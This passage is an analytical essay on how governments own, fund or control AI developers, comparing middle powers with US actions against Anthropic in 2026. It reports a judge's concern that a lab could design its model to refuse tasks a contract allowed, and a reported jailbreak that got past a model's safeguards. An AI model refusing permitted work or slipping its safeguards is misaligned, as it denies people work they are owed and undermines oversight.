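The Cohere merger comes closest. According to HCAMag's *Canadian AI developer Cohere to form ‘global AI powerhouse’ through merger*, the company will stay majority Canadian-controlled and keep its intellectual property in Canada, while the German government plans to take special rights of its own. Two governments are attaching national safeguards to one private company. But they are not paying for a joint training run, neither has the final say, and the United States is not involved.

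The merger looks more like Belfield's fallback for allies that the United States shuts out. Those allies could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. Belfield values this option mostly because it might give allies leverage in negotiations with the United States. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, is more enthusiastic about the general idea. He told Fortune (2026) in June that democracies should jointly back a small number of champions, which would presumably include Cohere.

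### How much the cases cover

Some possible futures depend mainly on how governments treat one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios: a US national project, light regulation of private labs, an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development, and a standoff in which states slow one another down by threatening sabotage. In a halt, governments would forbid labs from training frontier models. In a standoff, labs' security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what the labs were doing.

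All these lists are mainly about the US government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds a Chinese option called "state steering", in which officials guide private labs through registration rules, procurement, access to computing power and informal instructions. The lists are also less independent than they look, because Belfield draws on Aschenbrenner's essay, as do Barnett and Scher.

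| Possible end state | Middle-power counterpart? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Private labs under ordinary regulation | Yes | Private developers in Japan and Britain |
| Private labs with state contracts, subsidies or a minority stake | Yes | Mistral, Cohere and GENIAC |
| Private labs with a golden share | Yes | Yandex; perhaps Germany's planned stake in Cohere |
| State-owned lab | Yes | HUMAIN and the Technology Innovation Institute, neither of which the state took from private owners |
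| Private labs under state steering | Partly | South Korea's contest, though companies can carry on outside it |
| Private labs that need permission to train | No | Britain tests models, but only with the developers' consent |
| State veto over a frontier model's release | Partly | The EU's power to restrict or withdraw models |
| Government-led consortium of labs | Partly | Japan's reported plan for a new company, without any frontier labs |
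| Allied partnership | Partly | Cohere, without the United States or joint training |
| Central project with a monopoly of computing power | No | State-owned developers in the Gulf, which have no such monopoly |
| Lab whose bargaining power rivals the state's | Partly | Foreign labs in their dealings with Britain |
| International halt or mutual sabotage | No | None |

The pattern of coverage is more informative than the totals, which depend on how the rows are divided. The cases cover ownership and funding well, but they poorly cover control over training and release, which would matter most to a government frightened of a model.

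### A veto over release

Belfield describes how a release veto could grow out of ordinary safety testing. Companies would first share the results of their own tests with the government. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would then test the models too. Eventually a regulator would use the results to decide whether a high-risk model could go on sale, and could first demand more tests, better safeguards or further training.

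France and Germany, as EU members, already belong to an arrangement in which a public authority has legal power over the availability of frontier models. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw models sold in Europe, including American ones as well as Mistral's. Abu Dhabi and Britain are weaker examples. Abu Dhabi sets the terms for Falcon's release, but it does so as the owner, and Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot stop it.

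Still, developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and a company that had to withdraw a model from Europe could keep selling it elsewhere and using it for its own research. The US government could stop a release everywhere, because it has jurisdiction over the company, its staff and most of its computers. The middle-power cases are therefore useful evidence of how a regulator might remove a model from one market, but none involves a government blocking a frontier model's release worldwide.

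### A monopoly of computing power

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might be able to stop frontier training outside its own project without seizing any labs. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. If the government used those powers to claim nearly all the most advanced chips, private labs would still belong to their shareholders but could no longer train the largest models.

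The Act's scope is disputed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Act, read literally, allows such measures, but doubts they would be practical without support from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads it more narrowly, as mainly requiring companies to fill government orders first.

None of the middle-power cases comes very close to this end state. South Korea decides which teams in its contest get scarce government chips, but a company such as Naver can use its own. HUMAIN probably has a large share of Saudi Arabia's advanced chips, but the government did not take them from competitors. A secret project might exist without appearing in any public record, but a frontier project would be very hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, a frontier data centre in 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of electricity. HUMAIN's 35,000 authorised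 processors are far fewer, and the US government knows about them because it issues the licences.

The best precedent for secrecy is the US Manhattan Project. Belfield notes that the government hid part of the project's funding from Congress, the cabinet and even the vice president.

### Labs that can refuse

A lab might also become strong enough to bargain with its own government as a near equal. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading labs also understand their models better than regulators do. Segal thinks large technology companies could set safety standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from their models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

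Middle powers already have to deal with companies that have bargaining power. Britain's agreements with frontier labs are voluntary, so it has to keep the labs willing to cooperate. Canada's government worries that its AI companies will move abroad, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Soltys (*Why Canada invested in Cohere*, 2026) that buying equity in AI champions is part of a strategy to stop them leaving. Even a fairly small company has bargaining power if it can credibly threaten to leave.

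An American frontier lab would find that threat much harder to carry out, because Washington could try to block the export of its models and chips. The lab's power would come from the government's need for its models and from the damage a fight could do to the economy. Belfield notes that the technology sector makes up around a third of the value of the S&P 500. At the valuation Trinh reports, Cohere is worth less than 2% of Canada's annual output. None of the nine governments appears to depend on a domestic lab so heavily that it would have to accept the lab's refusal.

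When Washington restricted Anthropic in June 2026, foreign customers lost access because a state had power over a lab. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, used the episode to warn that countries are "dangerously dependent on a handful of big tech companies", but it is not an example of a lab's power over states.

### What the cases add

Forecasters could identify most of these options, including state ownership, without middle-power cases such as HUMAIN. Nearly all the precedents that Cheng and Katzke give for their tools are American. They cite General Motors (2009) for a majority stake, the railway company Conrail (1976) for a full purchase, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (2008) for government influence over a company's board.

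Yandex adds an option that the lists lack, in which a government forces a change of owner without formally taking the company or paying for it. Belfield thinks that nationalizing the big American AI companies would mean either paying the market price, which could run to trillions of dollars, or expropriating them. The Russian government avoided both by controlling the terms of a cut-price sale to private buyers. A careful forecaster might also have found this option in the United States, where a 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app's American business or face a ban.

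The cases are more useful as evidence about whether an arrangement works, though most are too recent to show much. HUMAIN is less than two years old. Cohere says its customer base has grown twentyfold in a year to 300, but that growth came before Canada's investment and so cannot be a result of it. The funding round is slightly better evidence, because private investors were willing to invest alongside a government that had attached conditions. None of these arrangements has yet been tested by a serious disagreement over a dangerous model.

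These arrangements have also had side effects that a list of policy tools would probably miss. In March 2026, the US Trade Representative named Canada's sovereign computing initiative as a trade barrier, according to the Canadian bank RBC. Supporting domestic AI can therefore cause trouble with the country that supplies most of the chips. The United States would not face quite the same problem if it favoured its own labs, though its allies could object.

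The Yandex sale broke up the company, because the Dutch parent kept several businesses outside Russia. That drawback might apply more directly to American labs, since one with offices and data centres abroad could split in a similar way if Washington forced it to change owners.

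## Does lacking the frontier explain these arrangements?

The nine governments have many ways to own or fund an AI company but very few to stop one from training or releasing a powerful model. The main objection to using them as a guide to the United States and China is that this gap exists because their countries lack frontier labs. A country without a frontier lab attracts little private capital for AI, has few advanced chips and has no leading model to control, so its government must first obtain capable AI. It can buy access to a foreign model, subsidize a domestic developer, or partner with a foreign company by offering land, energy or money. A government whose own companies are at the frontier already has capable AI on its territory and has to decide how far to control its use, protect it from theft and restrict its release.

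If the objection is right, two arrangements could have similar terms but different purposes. Canada is investing in Cohere so that a capable AI company grows in Canada and stays there. If the US government took five percent of OpenAI, as Sam Altman has reportedly suggested, it would acquire part of a company that already leads the field without government ownership. Canada's investment would then be weak evidence of Washington's reasons for wanting a stake.

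If lacking the frontier explains these arrangements, middle powers should be short of private capital and chips, and should spend public money mainly on adding capacity. They should also depend on foreign technology, even in projects that ministers describe as sovereign, and worry less than a leading power would about what their own models can do.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps the most complete list of such projects. To enter CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project has to pass three tests:

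- **Government support:** there must be a document, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a material contribution, such as money, land or computing time.
- **Sovereign intent:** the project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a national asset, for reasons of security, economics or culture.
- **Substance:** the public contribution must reach $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Where a government publishes no budget, the researchers look for evidence of public funding and judge the scale from things like hardware and model size.

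CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index grew from a single project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that share out computing time, makes up 59% of them. Models account for 32% and datasets for 9%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Infrastructure made up 80% of the new projects in the first half of 2026. Governments are mostly trying to get computing power, as we would expect if the objection were right.

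However, this result comes partly from the list's entry rules, which admit only projects meant to build domestic capacity. CNAS leaves out regulation that comes without investment, so a law requiring a licence for large training runs would not appear. It also leaves out ordinary purchases of commercial AI services, so the list undercounts governments that only buy them. The list excludes the United States and China because its main purpose is to track other countries, so there is no comparison group.

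The index is better evidence about how countries acquire AI. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of infrastructure projects. A government with a national data centre can stop relying on American cloud companies but still depend on American chips.

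About 63 of the projects involve models. CNAS counts 21 that train a model from scratch, or about a third, while its August essay puts the share at about 40%. The difference probably comes from how each figure counts projects that haven't disclosed their methods. Another 25 build on an existing model and disclose which one. Most of these adapt foreign models with openly published weights, and 14 use Meta's Llama.

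CNAS judges that all the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger models trained from scratch, with 519 billion. SK Telecom trained it on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, which it obtained itself.

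Yet the simplest form of the objection does not easily explain why training from scratch is popular. A government that only wanted capability would usually do better to adapt a foreign model, which is cheaper and often stronger. CNAS finds that more countries are training their own models because they fear that foreign providers could cut them off. They are paying extra to control their supply of AI, which is a different motive from wanting to control a model because it is dangerous.

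Governments' treatment of the finished models supports the objection more strongly. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analysed the 50 model projects in the index as of January 2026. Developers had published the weights of 37, some with restrictions on use, and had promised to publish those of six more. Only three projects were clearly closed. Nobody can take back a model's weights once others have copied them, so a government seriously worried about its own model would be unlikely to allow publication. The index's entry rules do not explain the result, because closed models can also qualify.

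### The spending gap

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Britain, France, Canada, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan together attracted about $23.4 billion, roughly a twelfth as much. The UAE and Russia are not among the report's top fifteen countries.

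Public money falls far short of filling the gap. Between 2013 and 2024, Britain committed $1.6 billion to public AI contracts, Germany $505 million and France $320 million, by Stanford HAI's count. India, a middle power outside the nine, has a national AI programme worth about $1.14 billion, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected 2026 capital spending of five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) above $700 billion, which would average more per day than India's entire programme.

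In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is about 5% of what the five companies may spend this year. Some of the companies' spending is unrelated to AI, and much of it pays for services to customers abroad, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

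A group of middle powers could in principle try to build a frontier model together. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told interviewer Tom Reed in June that a competitive allied model might cost $500 billion over four years. It would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, more than eighty times what HUMAIN has permission to buy. Leicht calls his figures educated guesses. He thinks that the rich democracies could jointly afford the project, but that no finance ministry would agree to pay for it. The project has no clear customers, and the US government could stop it by withholding chips or the American coding agents that the engineers would need.

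Japan shows that a lack of capital can be a result of lacking a frontier lab as well as a cause. Investors put only $1.1 billion into AI companies in Japan in 2025, while SoftBank's commitments to OpenAI are almost sixty times as large. Japan has money for AI, but its largest AI investor sent it abroad, to the leading lab. A subsidy from Tokyo is small compared with those commitments.

The Chinese figures are a bigger problem for the objection. Private AI investment in China was $12.4 billion in 2025, about twice Britain's and less than a twentieth of America's, so on this measure China resembles a middle power. Stanford HAI warns that the figure leaves out government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and advance its own priorities. Those funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A country can therefore have leading labs and still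 finance much of its AI industry with public money. French and Canadian funding arrangements might help a forecaster predict what Beijing will do, even if they don't help with Washington.

### Buying or building

A government that lacks a capable model still has several ways to get one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, describe the options in a framework for governments. From the least control to the most, they are roughly these:

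- **Buy access online.** The government pays for each use and needs almost no hardware. Its data leave its own network, and the supplier can change the price or withdraw the service.
- **Buy a private copy.** The vendor supplies a dedicated version, which can run in a cloud the government has approved. The data stay there and the model doesn't change without warning.
- **Mix the two.** The government buys a commercial model and trains it further, or connects it to confidential files. It can also set up a joint venture with a foreign company and keep the hardware at home.
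- **Adapt an open model.** The government holds the weights and can run them without permission, but may not know what data went into the original training.
- **Train from scratch.** This gives the most control and costs the most. Failed runs and experiments can bring the total computing bill to as much as four times that of the final run.

Singapore has used two of these options. Its government decided in late 2022 to develop SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, mainly because it wanted people in the country who knew how to train such systems. The team trained the first version from scratch, partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model prohibited commercial use. Once better open models were available under looser licences, the team adapted those instead. Adapting a model to make the 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION took about 76,000 hours of processor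 time, while Swiss public institutions used about six million hours to train Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch.

Singapore lacked a frontier lab throughout, so that lack cannot explain why its method changed. The quality and price of what it could get from others did change. The objection would predict this flexibility, because a government that mainly wants capability has little reason to insist on one way of getting it. Some of the people who wrote the framework worked on SEA-LION and Apertus, so they know the projects well but are not neutral about building models.

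Lu and colleagues define "building" as having strategic control over a model's development, whoever does the work. The builder could be a ministry, a public research institute, a state-owned company or a private firm under enough government influence. Their framework does not specify who should own the builder, so their reasons for building rather than buying apply equally to HUMAIN and Mistral.

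They also list the US government among the buyers because the Defense Department has a contract with OpenAI. This is a weak point in the objection, because the US government has no frontier model of its own and has to obtain them from American companies, much as the French armed forces obtain models from Mistral. The important difference is that American law covers the seller, which is why US officials could restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. A more careful version of the objection would be about jurisdiction over frontier labs.

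### Why Riyadh owns and Paris invests

None of the nine countries has a frontier lab of its own, since DeepMind is based in Britain but belongs to Google. This shared lack can help explain what the countries have in common, such as their spending on capacity. It can't explain why Saudi Arabia owns HUMAIN outright while France holds only a very small stake in Mistral, because that contrast must come from something that differs between the two countries.

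None of the nine countries has a frontier lab, which limits what any study of them can prove. If no middle power licenses large training runs, the reason could be that none has a model worth licensing, or that governments in general dislike the idea. These cases cannot show which explanation is right. But the differences among the nine may be explained by factors that are also present in Washington or Beijing, and the cases would then still be useful. The obvious candidates are national wealth, political system and legal tradition.

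Wealth alone doesn't explain much. By CNAS's count, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, although that total mixes firm spending with announced plans. Abu Dhabi used its money to set up a state developer, while Tokyo subsidizes private developers and takes no shares in them. Who holds the wealth may matter more. In Saudi Arabia and the UAE, oil income goes to state funds that already own much of the economy, so setting up a state-owned company is the normal way to start a new industry, including AI.

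Even a large state fund doesn't guarantee state ownership of a domestic AI champion. Norway has one of the largest funds in the world, but its rules require the fund to invest abroad. If state funds do make ownership more likely, that matters more for China, which has guidance funds, than for the United States, where the federal government has nothing comparable.

Political system fits the nine cases better. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Russia are authoritarian, and each has a major developer that the state owns or controls as majority shareholder (Sber, in Russia's case). None of the six democracies does. If three of the nine countries had acquired such developers at random, the probability that they would be the three authoritarian ones would be 1 in 84.

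That figure overstates the evidence because nobody specified the pattern before looking at the cases. The three countries are also all large oil and gas exporters whose governments dominate the industry. Canada helps a little to separate the explanations, since it exports a lot of oil, is a democracy and has no state-owned AI developer. But Switzerland is also a democracy, and its public institutions built Apertus. E-IR's *Why Late-Development Breeds Authoritarianism* argues that late industrialization is linked to authoritarian government and to businesses that depend on the state. If so, the political system may partly be a consequence of having started late.

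China is the most useful check on this explanation. It is authoritarian, yet private investors own several of its best-known labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Russia also left Yandex in private hands. Authoritarian governments may set up state developers mostly where no strong private one exists. If so, political system and distance from the frontier together help explain these arrangements, and Beijing would probably use pressure and funding before ownership.

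Legal and administrative tradition seems to affect the form of an arrangement more than its purpose. Hälterlein's study, summarised in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), connects Germany's AI strategy to ordoliberalism, the German school of thought in which the state sets firm rules for competition and otherwise leaves markets alone. That would help explain why Berlin didn't create a German HUMAIN. But Berlin now plans to take special rights in Cohere for one euro, which is hard to reconcile with leaving markets alone. *Who Can Change Course?* also cautions that national strategies are evidence of a government's ambitions, and that finding out what it does takes further work.

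Laws can also change when governments' aims change, as British takeover law did after the sale of DeepMind. American law would influence how Washington acted, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which makes contracts and regulation more attractive than seizure. But the war powers Congress has granted in the past are a reason to doubt that legal tradition would restrain a frightened government for long.

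### Gerschenkron's latecomers

The idea that late starters rely more on the state is much older than AI. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron developed it to explain why European countries industrialized so differently. *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) responds to Karl Marx's claim that an advanced country shows a less developed one "a picture of the latter's future". Gerschenkron considered this only half true, because being behind changes how a country develops.

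In his account, a latecomer can see what industry has achieved elsewhere but lacks the capital, skills and entrepreneurs that made it possible, so it has to find substitutes. English factories could pay for their growth out of profits. Germany, which started later, relied on large banks to raise money and guide companies. Russia was so far behind that only the state could fill this role. As a country catches up, it needs substitutes less. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, sets out the expected sequence for the most backward countries: the state leads first, then the banks, and finally companies finance themselves.

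Gerschenkron's theory partly avoids the problem with the sample, because countries can be behind to different degrees. Private investment is one crude measure of how far behind a country is.

| Country | Private AI investment in 2025 (US$ billion) | State's part in the main domestic developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.9 | No ownership |
| France | 4.4 | Small public holdings |
| Canada | 4.3 | Buying a small stake |
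| Germany | 3.9 | Planning a one-euro stake with special rights |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.0 | Full ownership through its state fund |
| South Korea | 1.8 | Support without shares |
| Japan | 1.1 | Support without shares |
| UAE | Under 1.0 | Full ownership |
| Russia | Under 1.0 | Majority ownership of Sber; approved Yandex's buyers |

The top of the table fits the theory fairly well, since the four countries that attract the most private money have no state-owned developer. HUMAIN's search for outside investors also resembles the later stages of the sequence. Japan and South Korea do not fit, because they attract less private investment than Saudi Arabia but have no state-owned developer. The measure is also flawed, because a dominant state company may discourage private investors, in which case state ownership would be a cause of low private investment. Nine countries are too few to resolve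 these problems.

Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, admires the theory but makes the serious criticism that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the classes and interest groups that compete to control the state. A country's need for capital does not by itself determine who will provide it or who will benefit. In Saudi Arabia, a ruling family that already controls the state fund can keep control of a new industry by owning it, whether or not private investors would have funded it. If that is the real reason for HUMAIN, the company would not become private just because the kingdom caught up. An American president might likewise want a stake in a lab for political reasons unrelated to being behind.

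The statistical evidence is also mixed. Good tested whether banks played their largest part in moderately backward countries by comparing bank assets as a share of national output in eight economies. Consistent with the theory, the share grew by 6.3% a year during Germany's industrial take-off, compared with 2.4% in England's and 1.3% in Russia's. But twenty years after take-off began, it was 0.16 in Germany, below England's 0.30 and Russia's 0.23. Crafts (2000), in *Development History*, reviews later tests and finds no clear support for the theory as a whole, although he thinks its insights about finance and the state remain useful.

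A more basic limit for AI forecasts is that Gerschenkron was explaining how countries pay for and organise industry. He gives a reason why one motive for state involvement should be weaker in the United States than in Saudi Arabia. His theory does not cover governments that intervene because they fear a product. A government might fear that an AI model could help someone attack the power grid, a kind of risk that Britain's cotton mills did not pose.

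### Leaders and followers in one comparison

Testing whether being at the AI frontier changes what governments do requires comparing leading and middle powers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared why the United States, China, France, India and Singapore pursue sovereign AI and which layers of the technology, from chips to applications, each builds at home.

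The study sorts motives into three kinds: national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (avoiding reliance on foreign suppliers), and soft power (influence through standards and culture). It lists the primary motive as national interest for both the United States and China, technological sovereignty for France, and soft power for Singapore, while India has all three. As the objection predicts, France is mainly trying to escape dependence on someone else's AI, and neither leading power is.

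These are short case studies based on official documents and leaders' statements, and a single label for a whole country leaves out a lot. China's reliance on domestic chips, for example, could equally count as technological sovereignty. The study compares how countries acquire and spread AI, not their powers over labs, so it cannot show whether having frontier labs makes a government more likely to restrict them.

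Its more useful finding is that every country, including the two leaders, has only partial sovereignty. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for more domestic semiconductor manufacturing and less dependence on foreign supply chains. The United States leads in models but relies heavily on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, an American chipmaker that had fallen behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC. It bought into a domestic company in an industry where the country lacked the frontier, much as Canada has with Cohere. If American labs lost their lead in models, Canada's reasons for buying shares would apply to the United States too.

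## How has the United States treated its frontier labs so far?

The US government bought a stake in Intel, in an industry where the country had fallen behind. The country leads in AI models, so Washington's treatment of OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals is direct evidence of how a state treats frontier labs based in its own country. During 2026 the government blacklisted Anthropic, caused it to withdraw its best public model for almost three weeks, set up a way for officials to see new models early, and discussed taking shares in the leading labs. Anthropic campaigns for AI regulation and has clashed very publicly with the administration, so the blacklisting and the withdrawal may not show how Washington would treat a friendlier company.

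### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

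In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

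On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

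Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic expected the measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

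The Pentagon wanted control over its own use of a model it already had, and did not ask for shares in Anthropic or a say in the company's research. South Korea's removal of Naver Cloud from its model contest is the closest middle-power case, since officials also withdrew support from a large company that had not met their conditions. But the Korean government did not interfere with Naver's private customers, whereas Hegseth tried to take many of Anthropic's away.

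Hegseth could press Anthropic this hard partly because he had alternatives. He told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. A French defence minister in a dispute with Mistral would struggle to find a comparable French lab. Middle-power cases may therefore understate how harshly a state with several frontier labs can treat one of them.

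The dispute is at best weak support for the mechanism claim, which is that the causes behind middle-power arrangements would operate in Washington too. Hegseth feared that a supplier could withhold something the armed forces needed, and governments that depend on American AI have much the same fear. Those governments respond by paying for a domestic alternative. Hegseth already had domestic alternatives, so he punished the supplier instead.

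### Two rulings on the blacklisting

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage them. The court suspended Hegseth's measures in March, and on 27 August Lin ruled against the government on most of the case.

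Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and had denied the company a fair process. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, so its only remaining specific reason was distrust of the company. Lin also thought that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. According to news reports, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, by about April. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

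The government did much better in the second case, which went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and concerned a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation. The judges said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict.

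On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (opinion quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the May hearing he had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every lab's models are unpredictable to some degree, so if the ruling stands, a future defence secretary who distrusts a lab may need little further evidence to exclude it.

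The two rulings can coexist. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon told the appeals court the designations were distinct actions. After September the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but Lin's ruling still blocked a government-wide ban or a boycott by contractors' civilian businesses.

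On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

American law has therefore restrained the government, but it has done so least where the government could invoke military need. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that the Constitution will keep the labs independent. If officials believed a model could decide a war, they would call almost any measure a military necessity, and the April decision suggests that some judges would hesitate to intervene.

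### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had given it to far fewer users. The company disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to separate its customers by nationality.

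The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said a demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, had alerted US officials, and suspects that intelligence agencies were involved. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified.

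Anthropic complied at once and negotiated. On 27 June the company said that the government had allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted its controls three days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra guardrails that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a less capable model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

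This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Although it was formally an export restriction, it removed a commercial product from the market worldwide, and the product's return required a change to how the model behaved. For nineteen days, the government had something very close to release authority over a lab in which it owned no shares.

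None of the nine middle powers has done this. The European Commission can withdraw a model only within the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but only the US government had jurisdiction over the company and could order it to cut off users.

The restriction is some of the best evidence for the objection that middle powers have the arrangements they do because they lack a frontier lab. Officials acted because they feared what a model could do in the wrong hands, as we would expect of a leading power if the objection is right. The restriction is also evidence against the strong range claim, that the nine cases cover everything that could happen. It does not quite disprove that claim, because an emergency order that lasted less than three weeks is not a settled arrangement.

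Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, and complained that this order had not followed such a process. If other labs take the same view, Congress would meet less resistance to a permanent release veto than to public ownership.

### Early access by consent

The White House prefers, at least officially, to seek voluntary cooperation from frontier labs. In late May it pulled back an executive order on the government's role in releasing frontier models, then issued a slightly modified version in June. According to The Cairo Review, the order creates a voluntary 30-day process through which developers of the most capable models can give the government access before release. Officials can run classified tests and must keep the companies' information confidential. The order does not require a licence or advance approval.

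Trump's order is less coercive than President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. Trump's order allows officials more access, since they can test the models themselves, but companies can decline.

Labs may have little of that freedom in practice. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation before major launches, whatever the order requires. A lab deciding whether to refuse would also have to consider what happened to Fable 5. But cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which received the directive even though it had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

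Britain's memoranda with the labs closely resemble the June order. Both let the government examine a model early if the developer consents, and neither changes who owns the lab. Britain relies on consent because it has little choice with companies that are based in the United States or belong to an American parent. Washington has authority over the companies but decided not to require a licence, and it can fall back on export controls or its own purchasing if a voluntary arrangement fails. A forecaster who looked only at the wording of the two policies would therefore miss most of the difference in power.

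### Public stakes in the labs

The US government has not nationalized any frontier lab, but in 2026 the idea of partial ownership became respectable in both parties. On 5 June Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in large AI companies. He imagined an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026). *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, the source of that account, also describes reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year.

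Under the reported plan, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and an investment fund would use them to share AI profits with Americans, perhaps through a dividend to households. An OpenAI policy paper had called for a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and the five percent figure followed in July.

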